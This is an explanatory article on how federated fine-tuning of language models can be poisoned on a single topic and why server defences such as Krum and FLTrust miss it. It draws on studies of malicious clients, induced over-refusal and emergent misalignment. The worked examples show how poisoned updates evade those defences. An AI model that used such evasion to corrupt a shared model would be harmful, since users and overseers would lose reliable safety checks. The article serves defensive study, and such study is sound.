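# Finding the topics on which a language model has been misaligned when the server holds no data on them

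## How can a model be misaligned on a topic that the server never tests?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. A central server sends the current model to the participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own private data and returns only the change in the model's parameters, called the update. The server merges the updates and sends the result out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it for phones, where the useful data (typed messages, photos) was too private or too bulky to collect in one place.

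Federated learning was later applied to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers adapt such a model to a purpose by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, often instructions paired with good answers. Companies keep these pairs private because they can hold sensitive information. *Towards Building the Federated GPT* (Zhang, Vahidian and colleagues, 2023), the first attempt at tuning a language model on instructions held by separate clients, gives the example of a pharmaceutical firm, whose pairs may contain the composition of a new drug or the results of a trial. Federated fine-tuning lets such firms train a shared model without revealing their pairs to each other.

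Fine-tuning also shapes what a model refuses. A developer's policy might be that the model should decline to write abuse about an ethnic group but answer a student's question about the history of that abuse. Training that adds a skill can undo this policy on one subject and leave it intact on others. The server never receives the training examples that cause this. It has only the model's parameters and behaviour, and it can test the behaviour only with prompts that somebody thinks to send.

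### One round of training

A large model has too many parameters to send back and forth every round, so clients usually train a LoRA adapter instead. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It leaves a layer's weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds the product of two small trainable matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $m$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times m$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $m$. The constant $\alpha$ scales the change. $A$ starts random and $B$ starts at zero, so the product $BA$ is zero and training begins from the unchanged model. Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB by using $r = 4$ and putting adapters on only two kinds of matrix.

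A round then goes like this:

1. The server selects some clients and sends them the current adapter. They already hold $W_0$.
2. Each selected client $k$ trains $A$ and $B$ on its own $n_k$ examples.
3. The client sends its new matrices, $A_k$ and $B_k$, back to the server.
4. The server averages them and starts the next round from the result.

The rule for step 4 is the aggregation rule. In the usual version it is a weighted average:

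$$A_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k \in S} p_k A_k, \qquad B_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k \in S} p_k B_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S} n_j}$$

Here $S$ is the set of clients in the round, and $p_k$ is the weight of client $k$, its share of all the examples those clients hold, so the weights add up to one. Since the server cannot count the examples itself, it has to either trust the count $n_k$ that each client reports or give every client the same weight.

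There is a wrinkle in this average. The layer uses the product $BA$, and the product of two averages is not the average of the products, as Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma (2024), in *FedEx-LoRA*, point out:

$$\Big(\sum_{k} p_k B_k\Big)\Big(\sum_{k} p_k A_k\Big) \neq \sum_{k} p_k B_k A_k$$

The left side contains cross terms $B_i A_j$, in which one client's $B$ multiplies another client's $A$. *PreLort* (2026) identifies these terms as the source of the problem. Because of them, the change in the merged model is not the weighted sum of the changes the server inspected. The gap is small while clients start from the same adapter and move little, because it then consists only of products of two small changes. The gap still lowers accuracy somewhat. When Singhal and colleagues added the missing remainder to the frozen matrix, the average score of Llama-3.2 3B on eight commonsense tests rose from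 83.57% to 85.99%, close to the 86.37% of ordinary central training. *FedFit* (2026) still describes averaging $A$ and $B$ separately as the standard approach.

### Who controls what, and who sees what

Suppose ten clients have 500 examples each, so that each has a weight of 0.1 when all take part. Nine train on ordinary material such as customer letters, code and contract summaries. The tenth trains the model to write hate speech on request. Before each release, the server runs a safety test with prompts about weapons, fraud and privacy. The model passes because none of the prompts are about hate speech.

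The scale of this example is close to what researchers use. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) also used ten clients with 500 examples each, although three of them were malicious and the server drew only three clients per round. With that sampling, a single malicious client would join about 30 rounds in 100 and carry a third of the weight each time. The other nine clients would do little to counteract its effect on the model, because their data has nothing to do with hate speech.

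The attacker in that experiment controls only its own training data. It wants a model that answers harmful requests and behaves normally otherwise. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) describes a malicious client that can also choose its learning rate and number of training passes, drop out at any round, and rewrite the loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small. The client multiplies the loss on examples from the target topic by a factor greater than one, so that local training gives those examples the most weight. The attacker does not control the aggregation rule or the honest clients in either paper.

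The server in this threat model is honest and follows the protocol. It keeps the reference model, which is the model before the suspect update, and has the merged model after every round. In the plain protocol, it also receives each client's adapter separately, and could attach any one of them to $W_0$ and prompt the resulting model as many times as it liked. It cannot see the clients' training examples or their conversations with their own copies of the model.

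Some deployments also hide the separate adapters from the server. They use secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols that let the server learn the combined update but not the individual ones. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (Oh and Bui, 2026) argues that such privacy measures remove the signals a server would use to notice that a model's safety is degrading. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments, but it surveys twelve benchmarks and finds no single framework that combines federated privacy limits with thorough tests of behaviour. Its argument is strongest for the personalised copies that clients keep. The server holds the merged model and can ask it anything, but has difficulty knowing what to ask.

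Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service face a similar problem. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) assumes that the provider has no access to the customer's training data and that the attacker succeeds because the model still does its stated task well, which hides the loss of safety. However, that provider deals with one customer's data at a time and does no merging.

### The same damage without an attacker

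The tenth client may not mean any harm. It might run a gaming forum and have trained on old chat logs that nobody cleaned. *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this unintended data poisoning. The client unknowingly trains on toxic material from private messages or unfiltered web pages, and the model learns to imitate it.

The simulation used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, and ten clients, two of which were active in each of 100 rounds. About 40% of the roughly 16,000 prompts were harmful, including hate speech and violence. The share of direct harmful requests that the model complied with on the AdvBench benchmark rose from 10.8% to 30.8%. Its score on a test of general knowledge was only slightly lower than after training on clean data (57.9% against 60.0%). But its score on a test of common falsehoods fell from 45.8% to 33.9%, so a server that happened to track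 truthfulness would have had a warning.

These figures show that careless data can misalign a model, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does. The researchers made part of their poisoned data by swapping the labels in a publicly available safety dataset so that the worse answer counted as the better one, and 40% is probably a far larger share of such data than most clients' logs contain. The harm also spread over many topics at once, and the researchers did not test contamination limited to a single topic.

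Filtering out harmful text would not solve the problem either. *Surgery* (2026) lists several earlier studies in which fine-tuning on seemingly benign samples weakened a model's safety. The careless forum and the saboteur look similar from the server's side, and which one caused the damage matters little for finding the damaged topic.

### What makes a topic misaligned

A definition needs a rate and something to compare it with. Let $v_t(M)$ be the probability that model $M$ breaks its policy on a prompt about topic $t$:

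$$v_t(M) = \Pr_{x \sim D_t,\; y \sim M(x)}\big[J(x,y) = 1\big]$$

$D_t$ is the distribution of prompts about the topic, $y$ is the model's answer to prompt $x$, and $J$ is the verdict of a judge, which equals 1 when the answer breaks the policy. The judge may be a person or a judge model, a language model that labels answers as safe, harmful or refusing. Write $M_0$ for the reference model and $M'$ for the merged one. Topic $t$ is misaligned if

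$$v_t(M') - v_t(M_0) \geq \delta \quad \text{while} \quad |v_s(M') - v_s(M_0)| \leq \varepsilon \ \text{ for nearly all other topics } s$$

with $\delta$ large and $\varepsilon$ small. Where to set them is a matter of choice. In the running example the rate for hate speech might go from 4% to 60% while weapons, fraud and privacy stay within a point or two of 4%. Real attacks can be about that selective: in a test on centrally trained models, Al Mamun and colleagues got average refusal rates of roughly 88% to 90% on the topics they had targeted and about 2% on unrelated ones.

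The targets were men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. They show a weakness in the definition, which requires somebody to decide where a topic begins and ends. Suppose the server tests "politics" and one in twenty of its prompts concerns the Democratic Party. A 90% refusal rate on those prompts raises the overall refusal rate for politics by only 4.5 points, which could be mistaken for noise.

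Having too few safety prompts on a topic can also cause problems. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports failure rates in 22 harm categories for WildGuard, a model that screens prompts and answers for harm. A defence that relied on a set of safety prompts reduced failures to zero in 12 categories, but the failure rate for physical harm rose from 0% to 10%. The paper attributes this to the scarcity of physical-harm prompts in the set. The increase is weak evidence because it may reflect a single failure in ten prompts, but an average over all 22 categories would have hidden it.

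A model can break its policy on a topic in several ways, and a test for one can miss the rest:

- **Harmful compliance.** The model does what it ought to refuse, such as writing the hate speech.
- **Refusal of harmless questions.** The model turns away people it ought to help. Al Mamun and colleagues produce this by pairing innocent prompts on the target topic with polite refusals, and they add near-identical prompts about other groups with proper answers, so that the model learns to react to the group and not to the question.
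- **Triggered behaviour.** The model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a planted phrase or condition, the trigger. On ordinary prompts about the topic, $v_t$ stays where it was.

Compliance with unsafe prompts and refusal of safe prompts are best reported separately. In the poisoned model that Zhu and colleagues trained, full compliance with unsafe prompts rose from 24% to 44%, while refusals of safe prompts fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. Judged only by its refusals of safe prompts, the model would have seemed to improve.

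### What "no data" can mean

A topic is uncovered when the server holds no prompts, examples or labels on it. This can happen for different reasons, some much easier to fix than others.

Sometimes only the *prompts are missing*. The server in the running example has a policy against hate speech but no test for it, and it could have a language model write one. Ye and colleagues had their server do something similar. It prompted a language model for harmful instructions and safe replies, added ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and fine-tuned the merged model on 1,000 such examples. They used the examples for repair, but the harmful instructions would also serve as harm probes, which are test prompts that show whether a model misbehaves on a given kind of harm.

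In other cases the *topic is unlisted*, meaning that nobody at the server has thought of it, so nobody asks for prompts on it. For example, a model might suddenly become reluctant to help lawyers. This would be easy to test for, but few lists of harms include it.

The hardest case is a *missing standard*, where the server may have the prompts and even the answers but still can't tell which answers are right. For example, the clients may be hospitals with different dosage rules, or a word may be a slur in one region and harmless in another. Comparison with the reference model shows that an answer changed, but this doesn't make the new answer wrong, since clients fine-tune in order to change answers. Oh and Bui add that clients may drift towards different standards of behaviour as their own data changes, which leaves no fixed standard to measure against.

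The methods open to a server differ in which of these gaps they could close, at least in principle:

| Method | Missing prompts | Unlisted topic | Missing standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the tested topics for side effects | Yes | Yes, if the damage spreads | Partly: it needs a standard only for the tested topics |
| A detector that reads the updates | Yes, it uses no prompts | Yes, if it still works on topics absent from its training | Partly: it flags an odd update and judges no answers |
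| A broad set of harm probes | Yes | Only if the set happens to reach the topic | No |
| Red-teaming, an active search for prompts that make the model misbehave | Yes | Partly | No, the search needs a judge |
| Inspection of weights and activations (the model's internal signals) | Yes | Yes | Partly: it may show what changed, but not whether the change is wrong |
| Tests by other clients | Yes, if one of them has prompts | Yes, if one of them works on the topic | Yes, if that client knows the right answer |

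"Finding the problem" can also mean noticing that something is wrong, identifying the client responsible, or identifying the topic. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. If a detector flags client ten's adapter as unusual, the server still doesn't know that the topic is hate speech, and the client may be an honest specialist. When Zhang and colleagues divided a public set of instructions among ten clients, some clients had no examples of certain kinds of task, so updates can differ for innocent reasons. Probing the merged model can reveal the topic without identifying the client. To identify the client as well, the server has to test the adapters one by one, which secure aggregation prevents. McMahan and colleagues even suggested that updates could travel through an anonymising network such as Tor, since the server can average them without knowing who sent them.

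Even if the server identifies and expels the client responsible, the merged adapter still carries what that client contributed in earlier rounds. The server could go back to an older copy and lose the honest work done since, or it could repair the model, which is much easier if it knows the topic. Zhu and colleagues compared two treatments of toxic examples that a small classifier had caught on the clients' devices. Deleting the examples left the model vulnerable to 25.6% of direct harmful requests, while replacing the toxic answers with refusals lowered that to 14.0%. The server would struggle to write such refusals for a topic it has not identified.

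## Why do the server's usual checks miss a corrupted topic?

A server that cannot see its clients' data can still examine their updates. It can compare the updates with one another, or compare each one with an update the server trains itself on a small trusted dataset, called the root dataset. Both checks come from earlier work on federated learning, much of it on image classifiers. In several experiments, comparing clients' updates with one another failed to protect language models. Those experiments did not test the root dataset check, but simple geometry shows why it should also fail when the root dataset contains nothing on the corrupted topic.

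### How much damage gets past the checks

In their ten-client experiment, Ye and colleagues tested defences that compare clients' updates. Seven honest clients trained Llama2-7B on LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, two public collections of real chats with language models. Three malicious clients trained it on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, taken either from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, or from MaliciousGen, which the researchers generated with another language model. After 100 rounds, the researchers gave the merged model the harmful requests in AdvBench and scored its answers in three ways: by searching for stock refusal phrases, with the judge model MD-Judge, and with a model trained to predict human ratings.

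They then repeated the training with six defences in place of the plain average. The table gives the percentage of answers that MD-Judge rated safe. Each column heading lists the honest clients' data first.

| Aggregation rule | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | WildChat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | WildChat, MaliciousGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 66.2 | 43.3 | 66.2 | 43.3 |
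| Plain average | 26.0 | 12.3 | 11.4 | 5.8 |
| Median | 23.9 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 10.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 26.4 | 14.0 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| Krum | 27.9 | 9.4 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
| DnC | 25.4 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| FoolsGold | 25.0 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 6.4 |
| Residual | 23.7 | 10.8 | 10.2 | 6.2 |

Ye and colleagues report in their abstract that safety fell by 70% and that existing defences recovered at most 4%, but their tables don't quite support either number. The largest fall is 54.8 points, from 66.2% to 11.4%, and Krum recovered 5.4 points of that. The defences appear more effective when safety is measured by refusal phrases. With WildChat and MaliciousGen, DnC raised that score from 30.6% to 45.6%, but it was 79.0% without an attack, so most of the damage remained.

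The ICLR 2025 version of the paper also varies the number of malicious clients, using WildChat and BeaverTails. One malicious client among the ten lowered the refusal-phrase score from 79.0% to 54.8%, and with Krum or DnC the score fell further, to about 48%. With two malicious clients, Krum raised the score from 36.2% to 53.1% and DnC raised it to 56.7%. With four, they made little difference. Plain averaging scored slightly better with three malicious clients than with two, so gaps of a few points probably mean little.

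A server that measured only the quality of ordinary answers would have seen almost no sign of the attack. On MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, the model trained with LMSYS-Chat scored 4.19 without an attack, 4.14 with the BeaverTails attack and 4.19 with MaliciousGen. However, the attack weakened refusals in general, so any server with a copy of AdvBench would have noticed the damage as soon as it tested the merged model.

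Al Mamun and colleagues tested attacks that make a model refuse harmless questions on one topic at a time. Their federated experiment again used ten clients and Llama2-7B, but all ten clients sent an update in each of 30 rounds. With one malicious client, the merged model refused 58.75% of prompts on the target topics when the client altered only its data, and 66.25% when it also altered its loss function. Refusals on unrelated topics stayed below 10%, though they were more common than in central training, where the rate was about 2%.

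The "below 10%" figure concerns the topics that the malicious client did not corrupt. The researchers report it for a 10% share of malicious clients, which is consistent with their claim that one malicious client is enough, because one client in ten is a 10% share.

With two malicious clients and the Democratic Party as the target, refusals reached 95% with altered data and 98% with an altered loss. The researchers then tried four defences:

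- *Multi-Krum* keeps the updates that lie closest to most of the others.
- *FreqFed* converts the updates into frequencies, as one might with a sound recording, and keeps the cluster of low-frequency components to which the majority belongs.
- *MESAS* puts the updates through several statistical tests and removes those that fail.
- *AlignIns* compares the direction of each update with the direction of the previous round's merged update.

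Refusals on the target topic stayed between 91% and 97% under all four defences. AlignIns did best, lowering the rate by only four points. A server could have noticed some side effects. The merged model refused 13% of unrelated prompts when the malicious clients altered only their data and the server used no defence. Its MD-Judge safety score also fell to 85 in the worst case, compared with 95 for a federated model with no malicious clients.

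### Comparing the updates with one another

One client that sends something extreme can distort a plain average. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no rule based on a linear combination of the updates can tolerate even one malicious participant. The reason is simple: whatever the other clients' updates add up to, the last client can choose its own so that the total comes out as it likes. They proposed a rule called Krum instead, which works as follows:

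1. The server treats each update $g_i$ as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter.
2. It measures the squared distance between every pair of updates.
3. For each update, it adds up the distances to the nearest $n - f - 2$ others, where $n$ is the number of updates and $f$ is the number of malicious clients that the server expects.
4. It adopts the single update with the smallest total and discards the rest.

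In symbols, with $N_i$ for the set of nearest neighbours of update $i$, the score is

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

Other rules look for outliers in other ways. The median rule uses the middle of the clients' values for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. DnC uses singular value decomposition to find the main direction in which the updates vary, then removes a preset number of clients that lie far out along it. FoolsGold instead lowers the weight of clients whose updates are too much alike, because one attacker may be running several fake clients.

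All of these rules depend on malicious updates standing out, which they often do in a classifier. If a client trains the model to label cats as dogs, its update conflicts with those of every honest client that has pictures of cats. Ye and colleagues argue that this conflict doesn't arise in a language model. A malicious client trains the model to answer harmful questions in detail, while an honest client trains it to answer ordinary questions in detail. Both are, in large part, teaching the model to follow instructions.

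To check this, they trained ten clients on five datasets, three ordinary and two harmful, with two clients on each. At round 100 they measured the cosine similarity between every pair of updates, which is a measure of how closely the two point in the same direction. The malicious clients did not form a visible cluster. Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients, and FoolsGold, DnC and Residual (a rule that reweights the updates) all gave some weight to malicious ones. FoolsGold should have had an advantage, since pairs of malicious clients shared a dataset and might have sent similar updates.

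Differences among honest clients also make these rules less effective. Suppose that ten clients send updates with a common part, which teaches the model to follow instructions, and that each of the nine honest clients adds a change for its own specialism, such as code or contract law. If these changes have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, then by Pythagoras the squared distance between any two honest updates is $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. The tenth client adds a change on hate speech of length 0.5, at right angles to the rest, so the squared distance between its update and each honest one is $1^2 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$.

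If the server expects one malicious client, Krum scores each update by adding up the distances to its seven nearest neighbours. The malicious update scores $7 \times 1.25 = 8.75$. An honest update scores $1.25 + 6 \times 2 = 13.25$, because its nearest neighbour is the malicious one. Krum keeps the update with the lowest score, so it would keep the corrupted update and discard all nine honest ones. The example is artificial because every honest client is a specialist and the malicious client has no specialism beyond its target, but the result requires only that the topic change be smaller than the ordinary differences between clients.

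Al Mamun and colleagues found that, in their setting with two malicious clients, the updates that induced refusals were closer to the previous round's merged model than the honest updates were. A rule that looks for distant updates would flag the honest clients first.

Their explanation is that a model which already knows how to refuse needs little change to refuse more often. They express this with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the model now refuses a prompt with probability $p$, the smallest change that raises this to $\alpha$ is

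$$D(\alpha \,\|\, p) = \alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}$$

Raising the frequency of a kind of answer from 2% to 90% requires a change of about 3.2 under the formula. If the model gives that kind of answer only once in a million times, reaching 90% requires a change of at least 12.1. The formula describes the model's answers and doesn't directly measure changes in its parameters, so the researchers also compared the two cases experimentally. They trained one adapter to refuse 100 prompts and another to give unfamiliar answers to the same prompts. The refusals needed smaller gradients, which set how far each training step moves the parameters.

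In the same setting, Al Mamun and colleagues found that updates teaching the model to answer harmful questions were farther from the previous model than updates that induced refusals. They also report that existing defences caught attacks of this sort when a trigger was involved. This is hard to reconcile with Ye and colleagues' finding that such updates blend in with honest ones. One possible reason is that Al Mamun and colleagues drew all their honest clients' ordinary instructions from a single dataset, Alpaca, whereas Ye and colleagues' similarity test used three. Using a single dataset probably made the honest updates more alike, so a harmful one was easier to spot.

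Ye and colleagues also tested the defences under poor conditions for any rule that compares clients. With only three clients per round and one expected attacker, Krum's formula leaves $3 - 1 - 2 = 0$ neighbours to compare. In 22 of the 120 possible draws, at least two of the three clients are malicious, so the majority that the median relies on is corrupt.

The rules still failed under better conditions. Al Mamun and colleagues gave Multi-Krum ten updates per round, two of them malicious, and the model still refused 92% to 96% of prompts on the target. Ye and colleagues ran larger groups of 50 and 100 clients with the same share of malicious ones, and the MD-Judge scores under Krum were 10.8% and 14.0%, against about 55% without an attack. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on the newer Llama-3.1-8B, where seven existing defences also recovered little. Ye and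 colleagues concluded that the server should repair the merged model instead of trying to filter clients.

### Comparing the updates with trusted data

The rules above have no independent idea of what a good update looks like. If most clients drift in a bad direction, the server drifts with them. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, addressed this by giving the server a small clean dataset of its own. Each round then runs as follows:

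1. The server trains the current model on its root dataset, just as a client would, and gets its own update $g_0$.
2. It computes a trust score for each client from the angle between the client's update and its own.
3. It rescales every client's update to the same length as $g_0$, so that nobody gains influence by sending a huge one.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust.

The trust score is the positive part of the cosine:

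$$T_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{g_i \cdot g_0}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right)$$

and the merged update is

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i$$

A client scores 1 if its update points in the same direction as the server's, and 0 if the angle between the two updates is 90 degrees or more. The server ignores clients that score 0.

Cao and colleagues tested this on five image datasets and one set of smartphone recordings of human movement, and it worked well. On a set of handwritten digits, a root dataset of fewer than 100 examples kept the error rate at 4% even when 60% of the clients were malicious and had tailored their attack to the defence. An attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error rate from 10% to 90%. Cao and colleagues say the root dataset must not differ too much from the clients' overall data. An uncovered topic breaks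 this condition by definition, since some client has data on it and the server has none.

To see what happens then, split a client's update into two parts. The first part, $u$, points in the server's own direction and has length 1. It might stand for better answers to customer letters. The second part, $v$, is the change on the uncovered topic. Assume that $v$ lies at right angles to $u$ and is half as long. The cosine between the client's update and the server's is then

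$$\cos(u+v,\,u) = \frac{u\cdot(u+v)}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert u+v\rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.5^2}} \approx 0.894$$

Suppose that $v$ makes the model write hate speech on request, and that $-v$ would make it refuse such requests more firmly. The updates $u + v$ and $u - v$ have the same length and the same overlap with $u$, so both have a cosine of 0.894 with $u$. The server would therefore trust a client that corrupts the topic as much as one that repairs it.

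The rest of the procedure does little to help. Rescaling shortens the corrupted update from 1.118 to 1, which reduces its topic part from 0.5 to 0.447. If the nine other clients all send exactly $u$ and so score 1, the topic part of the merged update is 0.040, compared with 0.050 under a plain average, so using the root dataset removes about a fifth of the damage in that round.

An honest specialist can score much lower than the saboteur. Suppose a client adds to $u$ an honest change of length 2 on a subject that the root dataset doesn't cover, such as a rare programming language. Its cosine is $1/\sqrt{1+2^2} \approx 0.447$, half the saboteur's score. Any threshold high enough to exclude the saboteur would therefore exclude the specialist too.

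All of this assumes that the angle is a right angle. There is some reason to expect that, because two random directions in a space with very many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. With ten million parameters, the cosine between them is typically around 0.0003. But the changes that training produces are not random, and the assumption can fail in at least two ways.

The server's check can help when the root dataset contains something related to the topic. Suppose the dataset includes refusals of other kinds of abuse, so that the server's direction leans towards the repair by 0.3 for every 1 along $u$. The corrupted update now scores 0.73 and the repairing one 0.99, a difference the server can act on. How much this helps depends on how far damage to one topic overlaps with behaviour on others.

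The assumption can also fail in the attacker's favour. If answering harmful questions resembles answering any question, then $v$ points partly along $u$. Suppose $v$ still has length 0.5 but has a component of 0.2 along $u$. The corrupted update then scores 0.93 and the repairing one 0.87, so the server trusts the corrupted update more. For induced refusals, $v$ might point partly away from $u$, because a root dataset of helpful answers teaches the model to answer.

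Cao and colleagues tested no language models, and neither Ye and colleagues nor Al Mamun and colleagues included FLTrust among their defences, so their results don't show which of these cases is typical. But the score carries information about a topic only to the extent that training on the root dataset changes the model's behaviour on that topic. The server could add suitable examples if it had thought of the topic, but the root dataset would then cover it.

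### Why averaging need not dilute the change

In a single round, the updates from nine honest clients largely dilute the tenth client's update. Cao and colleagues mention this dilution as the reason some attackers inflate their updates before sending them. The rescaling in FLTrust prevents that inflation. But training lasts for many rounds, and a change that nobody reverses stays in the model.

A small calculation shows how this works. Let $z$ be the model's position on the topic, where 0 is the reference model and 1 is the behaviour that the malicious client is training towards. In each round the client starts from the current merged model and closes a fraction $c$ of the remaining gap, and the server merges the result with weight $p$. If no other client's training affects the topic, then

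$$z_{t+1} = z_t + pc\,(1 - z_t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad z_T = 1 - (1-pc)^T$$

In the running example $p$ is 0.1. If the client closes half the gap each time, so that $c$ is 0.5, the model moves by 0.05 in the first round. It reaches 0.40 after ten rounds, 0.79 after 30 and 0.99 after 100. A smaller weight would slow the model's movement but not change where it ends up.

The outcome is different when honest clients hold data on the topic. Let them have a combined weight of $q$ and let each close a fraction $h$ of the distance back to 0 per round. The two pulls balance at

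$$z^* = \frac{pc}{pc + qh}$$

If all nine honest clients have data on the topic and each pulls the model as hard as the saboteur does, the model settles at 0.1, so averaging dilutes the attack. If only one of them has such data, the model settles at 0.5, and if none does, it goes to 1. Protection therefore comes from the clients who have data on the topic, and the number of other clients in the average matters little.

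The calculation simplifies a good deal. A position of 0.5 does not necessarily mean that the model misbehaves half the time, since behaviour can change abruptly as parameters move. The pull of unrelated training is also not exactly zero. Al Mamun and colleagues took a centrally trained model that refused about 90% of prompts on its target topics and trained it further on 1,000 examples about cricket. After 150 passes through the data, its refusal rate on those topics had fallen to between 19% and 27%, depending on the topic.

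In a federation, however, the malicious client can renew its contribution in every round it joins. Suppose that the unrelated training of nine honest clients undoes 1% of the change per round. If the malicious client pulls as before, the balance is at $0.05 / (0.05 + 0.009) \approx 0.85$. Forgetting this slow would remove the change after the malicious client left, but it does much less while that client keeps taking part.

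Neither group tested a case in which the honest clients had no data on the topic. Ye and colleagues gave their honest clients data in line with safety principles, which should have worked against the attack. Al Mamun and colleagues gave theirs a small share of safety examples and general instructions, some of which may well have concerned men, lawyers or politics. Both attacks still succeeded. An attack should meet less resistance on a topic where the honest clients have no data, but how much less is a guess.

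The checks described above can even weaken honest clients' resistance to the saboteur. Suppose that one honest client moderates an online forum and holds the only good data on hate speech. Because it is a specialist, its update looks unusual. The part of its update outside the server's direction has length 2, while the saboteur's has length 0.5, as in the earlier examples. FLTrust multiplies each client's pull on the topic by its trust score and then by the rescaling factor, which leaves the moderator with 0.2 of its pull and the saboteur with 0.8. If those factors stayed the same from round to round, and the two clients would otherwise pull equally hard, the model would settle at 0.8 instead of the 0.5 it reaches under a plain average.

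## Does misalignment on one topic show up on others?

The calculations in the previous section assumed that training a model to write hate speech doesn't change its behaviour on other subjects. If it does, the server might detect the misalignment without any data on hate speech. For example, the model might also become more willing to help with fraud or weapons, which the server in the running example already tests for. But if the change is confined to hate speech, those tests won't detect it however often the server runs them. Experiments since 2025 have produced both outcomes, and much seems to depend on what else the training data contains.

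### Damage that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python requests paired with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

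Betley and colleagues also trained models on a version of the data in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Those models passed the same tests, which suggests the bad intent implied by the data mattered more than the flawed code.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the areas made it broadly misaligned on 44 test prompts, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Turner and colleagues, who got 40%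 misaligned answers from a model with 14 billion parameters and studied adapters as small as rank 1 on a single weight matrix. A client's adapter is usually much larger than that.

How far misalignment spreads from one topic to others varies a lot. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers in one area at a time, then asked it eight general questions in three formats each. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The original model gave such answers 0.08% of the time. The rate rose to 4% after training on insecure code, 20% after harmful medical advice, 25% after harmful legal advice and 26% after harmful security advice. After training on good answers in the same areas, the rate was 1.3% or less.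 Each figure comes from a single training run, but a server that asked a few hundred general questions would probably have detected the changes caused by the medical, legal and security advice.

### From one kind of harm to another

In the running example, the saboteur removes a refusal instead of teaching bad advice. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) studies a case closer to this one. It fine-tuned two models with about 7 billion parameters each on compliant answers to remove their refusals on either cybersecurity or general safety, then measured refusals on seven topics. The table shows the percentage of test prompts that each model refused before and after fine-tuning.

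| Tested topic | Mistral, before | Mistral, cybersecurity removed | Mistral, safety removed | Qwen, before | Qwen, cybersecurity removed | Qwen, safety removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 7.5 | 17.0 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 5.0 |
| General safety | 94.0 | 75.0 | 25.8 | 98.0 | 83.0 | 13.2 |
| Toxicity (about women) | 100 | 100 | 93.0 | 100 | 100 | 62.0 |
| Bias (about religion) | 96.5 | 90.5 | 45.0 | 100 | 94.0 | 34.5 |
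| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 22.8 | 8.7 | 35.0 | 33.3 | 17.5 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 38.5 | 30.2 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 21.9 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 25.5 | 17.0 | 32.0 | 31.5 | 12.0 |

The cybersecurity change mostly stayed within its own topic. It spread to general safety but had no effect on toxicity, the topic nearest to hate speech. The safety change spread to almost every topic. Mushtaq and colleagues found a similar pattern using unlearning, which makes the model's own refusals less likely without showing it any harmful answers.

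The contrast is less striking than it looks because "safety" is a broad topic. The researchers took their safety prompts from four general benchmarks of harmful requests, so it is not surprising that the damage was general too. The fall in Qwen's toxicity score also came from training all of the model's parameters. With LoRA adapters, which clients usually send, Mistral lost only 7 points on toxicity. The researchers did not test whether removing refusals on toxicity affects the other topics, which is the direction that matters in the running example.

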